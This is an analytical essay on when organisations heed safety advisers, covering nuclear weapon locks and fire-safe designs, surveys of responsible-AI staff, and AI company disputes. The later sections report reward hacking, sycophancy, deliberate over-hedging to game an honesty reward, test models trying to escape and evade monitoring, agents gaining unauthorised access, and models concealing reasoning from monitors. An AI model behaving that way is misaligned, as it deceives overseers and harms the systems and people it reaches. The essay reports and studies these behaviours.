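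A coded lock, which the military calls a permissive action link, holds part of the arming circuit open until someone enters the right code. If a senior commander keeps the code, a guard or thief with the weapon can't use it. An early four-digit lock had 10,000 possible codes, and later versions disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. The locks couldn't stop a fire or crash from setting off a bomb.

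Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reproduces Iklé's recollection that he recommended coded locks and a rule that two people always control a weapon. By his account, RAND sent him to brief the Pentagon, and General Curtis LeMay ordered the Air Force to carry out every recommendation.

This account probably gives both men too much credit. The Air Force adopted the two-person rule, which needed no new equipment, but it resisted coded locks on its own bombers and missiles for years. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, were also working on safety at the time. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) dates the first sensors for warheads to 1958, the year of Iklé's study, so the sensors might have appeared without him.

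Congress had more to do with the coded locks. In late 1960 members of its atomic energy committee visited bases in Europe and found American weapons on allied aircraft, guarded in some places by one young American soldier. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went with them, asked Sandia about a lock, and engineers there built one to demonstrate. The committee took its concerns to President Kennedy, who in June 1962 ordered locks for weapons based in NATO countries. The locks reassured officials who feared that an ally might seize a weapon, and they let the US keep its weapons in Europe. Iklé had helped to spread the idea, but Kennedy adopted it when it solved a diplomatic problem for him.

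A lock can also fail if its operators don't want it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said in 2004 that the Air Force had set a similar code on its Minuteman missiles to all zeros. The Air Force denied this.

### Bob Peurifoy and the danger of fire

Bob Peurifoy, an engineer at Sandia, worked on another danger, that an accident could send electricity into a bomb's firing circuit. In January 1961 a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of its arming steps as it fell, and a single low-voltage switch stopped it from exploding. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. The conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

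In March 1968, two months after the Thule crash, a Pentagon official named Carl Walske set limits on the risk, including that a weapon in an accident should have less than one chance in a million of producing a nuclear explosion. Sandia set up a department to design for this requirement. Its engineers found that a burnt circuit board can conduct electricity where it was meant to insulate, so a fire could make connections that nobody had designed.

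Their solution has three main parts:

- A barrier shields the parts that fire the detonators from stray electricity.
- Two switches, called strong links, let power through the barrier. One needs a particular signal from the crew and the other needs the motion of a real flight.
- A weak link, such as a capacitor that the bomb needs in order to fire, fails in a fire before the strong links do.

If each strong link has a one in a thousand chance of closing wrongly and the two fail independently, the chance that both close is one in a million. But a fire could damage both at once. If that happened in one accident in 10,000, the risk would be about a hundred times the limit. The weak link guards against this by making the bomb useless before the strong links fail.

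Peurifoy took charge of weapon development at Sandia in 1973 and read the reports on past accidents. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), a history that draws on interviews with him, describes how he then pressed the government to fix or retire the older bombs. In late 1974 he got Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, to warn the Atomic Energy Commission in writing that many of the bombs on alert aircraft did not meet modern standards. Peurifoy had authority over the design of new weapons, and a version of the B61 bomb entered service with the new system in 1977. But he needed the military's money and consent to change weapons already in service.

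The military had several reasons to refuse to refit old bombs with new safety parts. Refitting used money that could buy new bombs, bombs in the workshop couldn't be on alert, and a new part might block an ordered detonation. Pentagon policy called for the most safety "consistent with operational requirements", which left the military to decide how much safety those requirements allowed. Officers also expected new weapons to replace the old ones soon, so refitting kept looking wasteful even as the new weapons were delayed.

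Peurifoy outlasted many of the officers who disagreed with him. Stevens writes that military postings tended to be short, while Sandia's engineers often spent whole careers on the same problem. The laboratory also protected its reputation for meeting delivery dates. When officials questioned its record, Peurifoy and a colleague documented that other agencies had caused every delay. That ended a dispute in which the agency in charge of Sandia could have lost some of its responsibilities.

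By the start of 1990 only about half of the US stockpile had the new electrical system. That year the directors of the weapons laboratories warned Congress about the SRAM-A, a missile that bombers carried on alert, and the press reported the danger. The government took the missile off alert aircraft. Congress then asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to examine the whole stockpile.

Drell's panel agreed with most of Peurifoy's arguments. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), it wrote that people had known about serious problems for at least a decade without addressing them. The panel wanted the new electrical system in every weapon. For bombs and missiles carried by aircraft, it also wanted explosives that are hard to set off by accident and plutonium cores that can survive a fire. It found "no technical reasons" for delay. In 1991 the Defense and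 Energy Departments issued a joint policy on weapon safety, as the panel had recommended.

### Do technical fixes succeed where strategic objections fail?

Engineers often lost arguments too, although these cases suggest that advisers should concentrate on engineering and leave strategy alone. Sandia's Project Crescent, a design for an extremely safe bomb, never entered service. Drell's panel questioned the warhead on the Navy's new Trident missile because the warhead contained ordinary high explosive and sat close to rocket fuel that could detonate. Safer materials would have meant a shorter range or fewer warheads on each missile, and the Navy kept the design. Naval weapons were also the main exception to the coded locks, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*. The Navy worried that a submarine cut off from its commanders would be unable to fire.

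Strategic advice could also succeed. Bethe and Eisenhower's other science advisers helped with a test ban, which affected every future weapon, but Eisenhower already wanted to stop testing if he could detect cheating. These results seem to depend more on what the advice required the owner to give up than on whether it was technical. Kennedy could order locks for his weapons in Europe and still keep them there, whereas the Scientific Panel thought a harmless demonstration would leave Truman without a way to end the war. Peurifoy's refits required the owner to give up more than the locks did but less than the demonstration, and he waited sixteen years for them.

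The comparison is also unfair because Peurifoy had more time. Franck's group had less than two months before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, after which it was too late for Szilard to try again. Peurifoy's campaign also looked like a failure after two months, but an engineer can try again with the next bomb.

The engineers also benefited from events they didn't control. The crashes provided evidence, and members of Congress helped them bypass the Air Force. The end of the Cold War made old weapons easier to give up. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert and retired the SRAM-A, along with thousands of other weapons. Peurifoy's work gave officials a list of the most dangerous weapons and a tested replacement for their electrical systems. Without him, many of the old weapons would probably still have been retired in the 1990s, but the new ones of the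 1980s might well have had the same faults.

The effect on accidents is harder to judge. Weaver notes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that no American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident or without authorisation, though there have been many close calls. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. If the old bombs had a one in a thousand chance of exploding in each accident, the chance of no explosion in all 32 would still have been about 97%. The lack of detonations therefore doesn't show whether the old designs met Walske's limit or missed it by a factor of a thousand. Drell's panel found that no accident had scattered plutonium since 1968. The Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on constant alert that year, nine years before the first bomb with Peurifoy's system entered service.

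Histories of weapon safety also tend to feature Iklé and Peurifoy because the government eventually did much of what they wanted. Engineers whose proposals were rejected in budget meetings are harder to find. The failures of 1945 and 1949 are famous partly because so much depended on them. High stakes may also justify making an objection that has little chance of success, since persuading a president not to start an arms race could prevent many kinds of disaster, while a lock makes one kind less likely.

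## What do safety and ethics staff say helps or blocks them?

AI companies rarely publish the memos in which their staff argue over a product, so researchers have mostly had to ask the staff themselves. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people in industry who work on fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and similar matters. The staff in these studies describe growing interest in their work and more official jobs doing it, but they say companies still give them little time, money or authority.

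### How the researchers know

Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 and workshops in 26, and some studies combined methods. Researchers watched people at work and questioned them as they went in only three studies, and ran controlled experiments in only two.

Interviews can show what frustrates staff and which arguments they have tried. They are much weaker evidence of influence, because an adviser may not know what a manager would have done without her warning. If her advice failed, she may blame the company's leaders when the problem was her own argument.

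How researchers recruit people also affects their findings. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25. Many of the others declined because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because company lawyers advised against it, so the study probably missed some of the people with most to lose. The researchers also told participants that they were interested in barriers and challenges, which made participants likely to mention some.

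Most of the studies in the review concern older kinds of AI, such as programs that predict or classify. Few look at generative AI, which produces text and images. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where they think the pace and the stakes may create different pressures. Staff at those companies may well recognise the complaints below, but nobody has shown that the complaints are as common there. The review covers papers up to August 2025, so it doesn't cover the expansion of safety monitoring in 2026.

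### More staff, but not much more support

Before about 2022, many developers told researchers that fairness or transparency had nothing to do with their work, but this has become rarer. The best evidence comes from Emmanuelle Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. In the second interviews, they saw their field taking AI ethics more seriously. Other studies compare different groups of people in different years, so some of the change they report could be due to differences between the groups.

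The work has also become more formal. In the early studies, a developer might find a bias by chance and look into it with a few colleagues. Since 2023, more participants have described regular fairness tests, dedicated jobs and review boards, and some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give safety and ethics work lower priority than other AI development. This count doesn't show what share of companies do so, because many papers cover the same few large firms and researchers often look for obstacles. But the complaint has barely changed since 2019, even as the number of specialist jobs has grown.

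Staff say they have to fit their tests into schedules and budgets that product teams set. When they have only a few days before a launch, they can check a system for obvious bias but not investigate its cause. Engineers who could help are busy building the product. According to Deng and colleagues, even managers who work on responsible AI often put new hires into product development. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where discrimination is already illegal, companies often make fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone who knows how to do it.

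Pay and promotion have the same effect. A company may judge its teams by a "North Star" metric, a single number such as monthly users or revenue that everyone tries to raise. Ali and colleagues interviewed one employee who had been told that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics or fairness a North Star metric. Another, an intern, had to find proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than limiting its use. He never saw anyone produce such proof. The product team didn't have to prove the opposite, so the feature stayed as it was by default.

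### Everyone thinks someone else decides

The ethics staff in Ali's study thought product managers held the power, because they control a product's schedule and resources. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers about this for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewing 25 in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveying 303 people in related jobs in several countries. The managers mostly saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by those above them, rather than "gatekeepers" who decide what is acceptable. One said that so many teams had to approve a product that he trusted his colleagues to have checked it already.

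If advisers and product managers both describe their own positions accurately, an adviser can spend months persuading a manager who doesn't feel free to act. But the managers' account is convenient for them, because a manager who sets the timetable decides whether a test takes place, even if she considers ethics another department's job.

In the survey, 77% said that they or their team had trouble knowing what "responsibility" meant in practice, and 37% mentioned a lack of incentives. They had mostly taken steps that one person could take alone:

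| What respondents had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Considered privacy and protected data | 47% |
| Taken training in responsible AI | 43% |
| Asked about a model's data or limits | 38% |
| Tested for bias | 30% |
| Audited an AI tool | 25% |
| Attacked a model on purpose to find its faults | 14% |
| None of the listed actions | 20% |

Smith and colleagues then compared these people's workplaces. People at workplaces with clear incentives did more audits and bias tests, but were not reliably more likely to protect data or be open about how a system works, which cost little and cause no delay. People with committed leaders did more of all these things. The largest figure in the study was for deliberate attacks on a model. The odds that a respondent had carried one out were 14.4 times higher if their employer had a policy on generative AI.

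The 14.4 figure is a ratio of odds, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. If 5% of people without a policy had attacked a model to test it, 14.4 times the odds would mean about 43% of people with one, or roughly nine times as many. More importantly, a company that decides to start such tests may write the policy as part of the same plan. The respondents reported both their employer's policies and their own good conduct, and only half of them gave "product manager" as their role. Google paid for the research. The results show which practices go together, but not whether more testing would follow if an adviser won a new policy.

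It can also be unclear which team is responsible for a problem. For *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people at their own employer, a large technology company, about whether its AI products suited people with disabilities. A manager described a fault that the hardware and software teams passed back and forth "like a hot potato". A data scientist whose product relied on another team's model and went to outside customers asked who would be responsible if, for example, the model generated more people of colour than others.

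Ethics reviewers at this company checked for bias by race and gender but often left out disability. The detailed accessibility rules dated from before generative AI and covered little of what a model might produce. The two sets of rules could also conflict. One team wanted to let blind users ask questions about images, but the company's safety filter would block descriptions of some images that sighted users could see. A safety analyst thought, with good reason, that the team should go against the safety policy.

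### The tactics, and what they cost

Advisers who lack authority have to persuade people, and many begin by presenting safety as product quality. One researcher told Ali and colleagues that she almost never says "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers. She learns each team's jargon and offers to help make a better product. This gets her into their discussions, but it gives her little to argue with when the safer product is slower or less popular. It can also narrow what she asks for. At the company Moharana studied, executives were keen on accessibility features that everyone would use, just as people with prams use kerb ramps built for wheelchairs. An adviser who argues for features on those grounds will find it harder to get money for one that only deaf users need.

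Many then look for an ally. A member of a trust and safety team asked around to learn whose opinion counted in each product team, then worked with that team's manager to get those people into the meeting where he presented his results. This work takes time and earns no credit, and the ally may move. The intern in Ali's study had three bosses in three months. A manager in Moharana and colleagues' study found an accessibility expert who could help her team, then lost that contact in a reorganisation and layoffs. Turnover helped Bob Peurifoy, who stayed at the Sandia weapons laboratory for decades while the officers who opposed him moved on.

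Some advisers build tools so that colleagues can run tests without asking them. A good tool can reach far more products than one person could review, but its maker loses control over how people use it. Engineers who received fairness tools often asked whether they needed to score 80% or 85% to pass, when there was no agreed passing score. In a 2023 study that Deng and colleagues describe, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to support calling the model fair. In another study, people tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded sex, which often fails because other details, such as job history, can reveal a person's sex to the model. An adviser may then have to persuade colleagues not to trust a good result from her own tool.

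A law gives an adviser an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill, and the law can help her even before it takes effect. Deng and colleagues report that companies wrote policies and hired staff because they expected regulation. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared people's priorities, which the reviewers attributed to existing privacy laws. But when an adviser cites a law, her case depends on its wording. Her position weakens if legislators delay the law or water it down, and managers may treat the legal minimum as all they need to do. She also loses some influence to the lawyers, who will decide what the law requires.

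Warning of bad publicity is a cruder version of the same argument. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019, when few companies had rules of their own. Some asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. One took screenshots of an algorithm's worst results and sent them to influential colleagues. Screenshots are hard to dispute and take minutes to make, but they work best for harms that a reporter could show in a single picture. An adviser who predicts a scandal too often will also lose credibility when none comes.

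Some advisers openly ask a team to slow down or stop. One of Ali's interviewees said that being loud about this was risky. The process had no place for such requests, so she had to appeal to the company's leaders. The trust and safety worker who was careful about meetings had left an earlier job where he had started the company's ethics work. He expected to find a serious fault just before or after a launch, without the seniority to stop it or any protection if he went public. Several others mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in 2020 as a warning. Ali and colleagues argue that the risk is greater for people from marginalised groups, who may feel more obliged to speak up and meet more hostility when they do. Their 25 interviews support this but are too few to measure the difference.

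Rakova's team also presented early results to a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups wanted a veto over AI systems. They suggested giving it to people at many levels, from ordinary employees to outside investors, with nobody able to overrule it. Such a veto would remove the need for most of these tactics, but it is hard to imagine an owner agreeing to it. If ten people each had a veto and each independently objected to one system in ten, only about a third of systems would go ahead.

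### Doing the work nobody asked for

Many advisers first gain influence by volunteering. Eleven of the 26 people in Rakova and colleagues' study did their responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and some had trouble getting it counted in their performance reviews. In several companies, volunteers investigated a model that was about to go into use, and their findings led managers to set up a full-time team.

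A manager in Moharana and colleagues' study joined a new AI product team and found that its requirements document didn't mention accessibility. She added a demand that the first launch meet the company's mandatory accessibility standards, borrowed testers from another team and kept reminding everyone. After six months the lead programme manager offered some resources, which she thought happened because people were tired of hearing about it.

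The original document, which records the team's plan before she intervened, suggests that she changed what the team worked on. Her influence on the finished product is less certain, since the company already required products to meet those standards and might have caught the omission before launch. She also did a second job for half a year without being assigned to it. If a company learns that someone will do such work for free, it has less reason to pay for it.

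*To Hive or to Hold?* (2015), by the sociologist Ruthanne Huising, found that researchers were more willing to make changes requested by safety specialists who did their own menial work. Huising observed two groups of specialists responsible for safety in university laboratories. Both had formal authority over the researchers, who didn't necessarily do as they were told. One group handed its menial tasks to other people. The other kept them, and so spent time in the laboratories, learned how each one worked and became familiar to the scientists.

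Huising watched the work as it happened, so she could see how the authority developed without relying on the specialists' own explanations. Because the two groups worked in similar surroundings, the general workplace culture is less likely to explain the difference between them. But there were only two groups, and they dealt with different hazards under different rules. Scientists may also cooperate more readily over a danger they already take seriously, regardless of who does the menial work.

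For an AI company, the nearest equivalent might be a safety researcher who fixes broken tests or sorts through alarms for a product team. She would see the faults for herself, which could help with the poor flow of information in large companies that Shlegeris's critics described. However, Huising's specialists already had formal authority, and their menial work made it effective. She didn't show that the same work gives authority to someone who has none, and the experience of the volunteers in Rakova's study suggests it may just lead to more menial work.

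### Banks with stronger risk managers

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, examined a similar question about formal rank quantitatively. A bank's risk managers are somewhat like safety advisers because they warn about loans and trades that make money for other departments. Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of how strong risk management was at large American banks, which included whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

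They compared each bank's score on the index with its share losses on its worst days, a measure of extreme risk. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had smaller extreme losses and fewer bad loans during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower extreme risk in the next.

Banks with stronger risk managers might take less risk because cautious banks both respect their risk managers and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the managers have no influence of their own. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by measuring the index of risk managers' strength before the risk and by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture. These methods can't rule out a change that affects both the managers' strength and the bank's risk. For example, a bank's directors might become worried about risk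 in 2005, promote the risk officer that year and order less lending in 2006. The figures would show a stronger risk manager followed by lower risk, although the directors would have cut lending without the promotion.

Even so, this is stronger evidence about what companies do than a survey that asks staff about their employer and their own behaviour at the same time. Researchers could build a similar index for AI companies from the head of safety's pay and rank, whom they report to, and how often the board's safety committee meets. Measuring the outcome would be harder. Researchers can measure a bank's share price every trading day, but an AI company may go years without a serious accident whether its safety staff are strong or weak. They would have to count smaller things, such as how often launch plans changed after a safety review, which would require documents that companies now keep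 private.

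## When have AI companies followed safety advice, and when have they overridden it?

A few disputes over safety advice have become public because staff left, reporters found out, or the company had to explain something that went wrong. In the best-documented cases, outsiders know roughly who gave the warning and with what evidence, and what the company had planned to do.

### The computing power that OpenAI promised

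In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led the team. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. The team justified its work with arguments about future systems, because nobody could yet demonstrate the failures it wanted to prevent.

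Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that the team had struggled to get computing power. About half a dozen people told Fortune magazine that month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and had never given it anything close to the 20% it had promised. OpenAI broke up the team at about the same time. The promise hadn't specified how much the team would get in any one year, so managers could refuse each request without openly breaking the promise. They also had a strong reason to refuse, since any chip the team used was unavailable for products or training runs.

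By 2026 OpenAI was much more willing to give up computing power. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in September that it had shifted 5% to 10% of its computing resources away from training while it tightened its safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review interview. That is a smaller percentage than OpenAI promised in 2023, but probably a larger total, because its computing power has grown so much since then. Chen spoke two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The safeguards protected the company from a kind of damage it had already suffered, whereas Superalignment had been preparing for systems that didn't exist.

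### Testers who felt that something was off

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The update did well in automated tests, and users who tried it in an experiment preferred it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so the testers had no figures to weigh against the favourable results.

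OpenAI released the update to everyone on 25 April. Users soon posted conversations in which ChatGPT praised absurd business ideas and congratulated someone on stopping their medication. On 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had made "the wrong call" by trusting users' reactions over testers' unease.

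Following the testers' advice would have been a minor inconvenience for OpenAI, perhaps delaying a routine update by a few weeks while customers kept using the old version. But managers may have had fair reason to doubt the advice if the testers, like the worrier in Calvert's model, also often objected to harmless updates.

The testers had no influence on the release, but they probably had some on the rules OpenAI adopted only after a public embarrassment. The company said it would now treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it couldn't measure them and experiments with users looked good. It also promised to test for flattery. A tester who had the same feeling about a later model could therefore cite a rule and perhaps a test result.

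### ChatGPT's "adult mode"

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would start offering erotica in December to adults who had verified their age. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of product policy, opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that she had told colleagues that OpenAI's measures against child-exploitation content weren't effective enough and that the company couldn't reliably keep adult material away from teenagers.

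OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January, after a leave of absence. According to the Journal's sources, the company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Outsiders can't tell from the timing whether OpenAI retaliated against her for an objection or acted on an unrelated complaint, because someone whose job is to review products will nearly always have objected to one recently.

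The Journal reported in March that OpenAI's council of outside experts on wellbeing had also unanimously opposed the plan in January. It reported that the company's system for guessing users' ages had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have let through about 12 million of them.

OpenAI had already missed its December date for the feature. In late March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely after objections from staff and investors. Beiermeister, who had wanted this outcome, had lost her job less than three months earlier.

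Altman's announcement shows what OpenAI intended before it received most of this advice, so something clearly changed its plans. But the age checks weren't ready, investors were unhappy, and the company was dropping side projects to concentrate on coding and business customers. Any of these might have been enough to change the plans without Beiermeister's objections. Her objections might have mattered most after she left, once investors had learned of them from the Journal.

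### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised not to train models beyond certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards, and to pause if it had to. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now says it would delay development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was serious.

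Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to make commitments alone while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that tests were too imprecise to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments hadn't passed the rules it had hoped for, and that no single company could meet the strictest security standards without outside help. It replaced the pledge with published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

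This rule was looser, but it is hard to call it overridden advice, because Holden Karnofsky, who has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI, worked on the new version and defended it publicly. Critics outside Anthropic worried that without a fixed stopping point, the company could accept a little more risk with each model. Anthropic made the change during a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its AI model Claude. On the same day, it let staff start using an early version of a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The timing could be a coincidence in either case, since a policy like this takes months to draft.

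The change gives advisers less power when they report bad news, even with the same evidence. Suppose a tester finds that a new model has crossed a threshold and that its safeguards don't work. Under the old policy, Anthropic's leaders would have had to stop or break a public promise. Under the new one, they can read the report, explain their reasoning and carry on.

The old pledge would also have put everyone involved under pressure not to make a finding if it could halt the whole company. A tester who was 60% sure might have called the result inconclusive. Findings with milder consequences are easier to report honestly. Whether advisers gain or lose influence overall depends on how often leaders act on findings that no longer bind them.

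Anthropic has since slowed down at least once. According to InfoCom, it delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by six weeks for its new advanced models, and said no safety incident had prompted the decision. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, although outsiders can't tell whether the old pledge would have led to a longer delay.

### Three days of training thrown away

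In the same month that it dropped the pledge, Anthropic reversed part of the training of Mythos Preview because the model was learning the wrong things. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) gives the fullest account. During reinforcement learning, the model began writing comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that weren't supposed to have one. It had also found that it could exploit a reward for honesty by adding more and more warnings and qualifications, which raised its score. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved three days earlier, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

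The evidence was specific, and anyone could check it by reading the model's output. The company lost three days of computing time, while the alternative was a model that hedged everything it said, which customers would have disliked as much as safety staff did. If the engineers running the training made the decision themselves, nobody had to persuade an owner. The episode is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will act on a warning when doing so requires little sacrifice and improves the product, but weaker evidence of how it would respond if acting required a large sacrifice and didn't improve the product.

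By spring, Anthropic had a bigger problem. It was creating training tasks faster than its software and staff could check them, and alerts that needed a human decision were piling up. In April the company froze changes to the tasks it used for its production models for about a month and rebuilt much of the review process. It found faults in more than 10% of the tasks and had to repair and certify them before using them again. Some human reviewers had also dismissed real problems as false alarms, so those warnings never reached anyone with the power to stop the training.

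Anthropic also tested what might happen if it ignored such faults. It trained a model on 80 tasks that had previously allowed cheating, then put it in demanding simulations. The model tried to escape from a simulated test environment, attack simulated computer systems, change its own reward and avoid monitoring. Models that Anthropic had trained for customers did none of this in the same tests. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because a normal training run would mix bad tasks with many good ones. Still, advisers can now point to a demonstration of the failure they are warning about, which Superalignment never could.

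Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the general public. The company explained in the model's system card, which reports its test results, that the large increase in the model's abilities led it to limit access to a few partners who used the model to defend computer systems. The decision reduced sales but won Anthropic attention and the goodwill of some important customers.

Following advice about training didn't prevent other safety failures. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a contractor's test environment mistakenly gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) blames poor security and two faults in the models: reasoning towards a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company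 said it had described both faults in earlier system cards, but it hadn't fixed them. In an earlier assessment, it had judged that the models' willingness to misbehave on difficult tasks didn't make significant harm much more likely, and had rated the overall risk "very low".

### OpenAI slows down and shelves a model

In July 2025, a week before OpenAI was due to release an open model, which anyone could download and run, Altman postponed it indefinitely. He said the company needed to test it further and review the riskiest areas, because a model can't be taken back once people have downloaded it, according to Liberal.gr's *Νέα αναβολή για το μοντέλο GPT-5 με εντολή Άλτμαν*. OpenAI released it about three weeks later.

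Safety was a good reason for that delay, but perhaps not the only one. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released a strong open model on the day of Altman's announcement. The OpenAI vice president in charge of the project said the company wanted a model it could be proud of in every respect. OpenAI might also have used the extra weeks to improve the model's performance.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* confirmed that the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra both contributed to the much larger slowdown of August 2026. The company paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

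Fortune (2026) described the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as partly a response to a letter that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed in July. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development. They didn't ask for an immediate halt, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), and they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Because leaders of both companies signed it, the letter may have reflected worries they already had more than it changed their minds.

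In addition to the two weeks, OpenAI said that stricter security required a lot of engineering and caused significant expense and delay to its research, and in August many of its experiments were still waiting for safer environments, as Help Net Security reported. The company moved safety and alignment experiments first, so safety researchers got back to work before some of their colleagues.

The clearest case of researchers stopping a launch is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed internal safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. According to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns, and the company announced the delay on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's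 head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's tendency to do things nobody had authorised.

The planned October launch is a good baseline, but OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. It had just paused training of its most advanced models after one of them got onto the internet, Australia had complained that OpenAI took 84 days to report a breach of its health system, and the heads of AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day. A bad launch would have been unusually embarrassing. The Wall Street Journal broke the story before OpenAI confirmed it, which is slight evidence that the company didn't cancel the launch for good publicity.

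The delay was fairly short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks for a new version, depending on the planned release date in October. If OpenAI repaired the faults in that time, the researchers got a safer model after only a modest delay. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same honesty tests to know whether it did.

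### Staff who want to go further

A week after that release, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted the companies to go well beyond a delay and stop training new models altogether, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people described the debates inside the two companies to Axios. They said that unreleased models were far more powerful than anything on sale and had proved difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely, though some thought the problem was fixable.

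The sources said that as models improve, they get better at earning rewards in training by cheating, including by getting round safeguards. Researchers had relied on reading models' written reasoning to catch them misbehaving, but the sources said the most advanced models now write down less of their reasoning and sometimes give a false account that satisfies the people or programs checking it. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were and feared that they would put profits first.

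The report has clear limits. Its two dozen sources are anonymous, some work outside the companies, and they are few compared with the companies' staff. People who are alarmed also have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who aren't, and the report gives no figure for how many employees want training to stop. But OpenAI has acknowledged some of these problems, so the disagreement is mostly about what to do.

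One proposal was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which a ban on public releases wouldn't have prevented. Keeping models internal would protect the public from customers who misuse them, but fewer outsiders could find the models' faults. Employees who doubt that anyone can control the models would be more consistent if they asked the company to stop training them, but that request would also cost the company the most.

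Anthropic's spokesperson also said that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and mentioned that it had delayed pretraining. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company agreed to stop training or releasing models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the report included no executive's reply to the charge about profits. The article also quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it indefensible to delay action until the next year.

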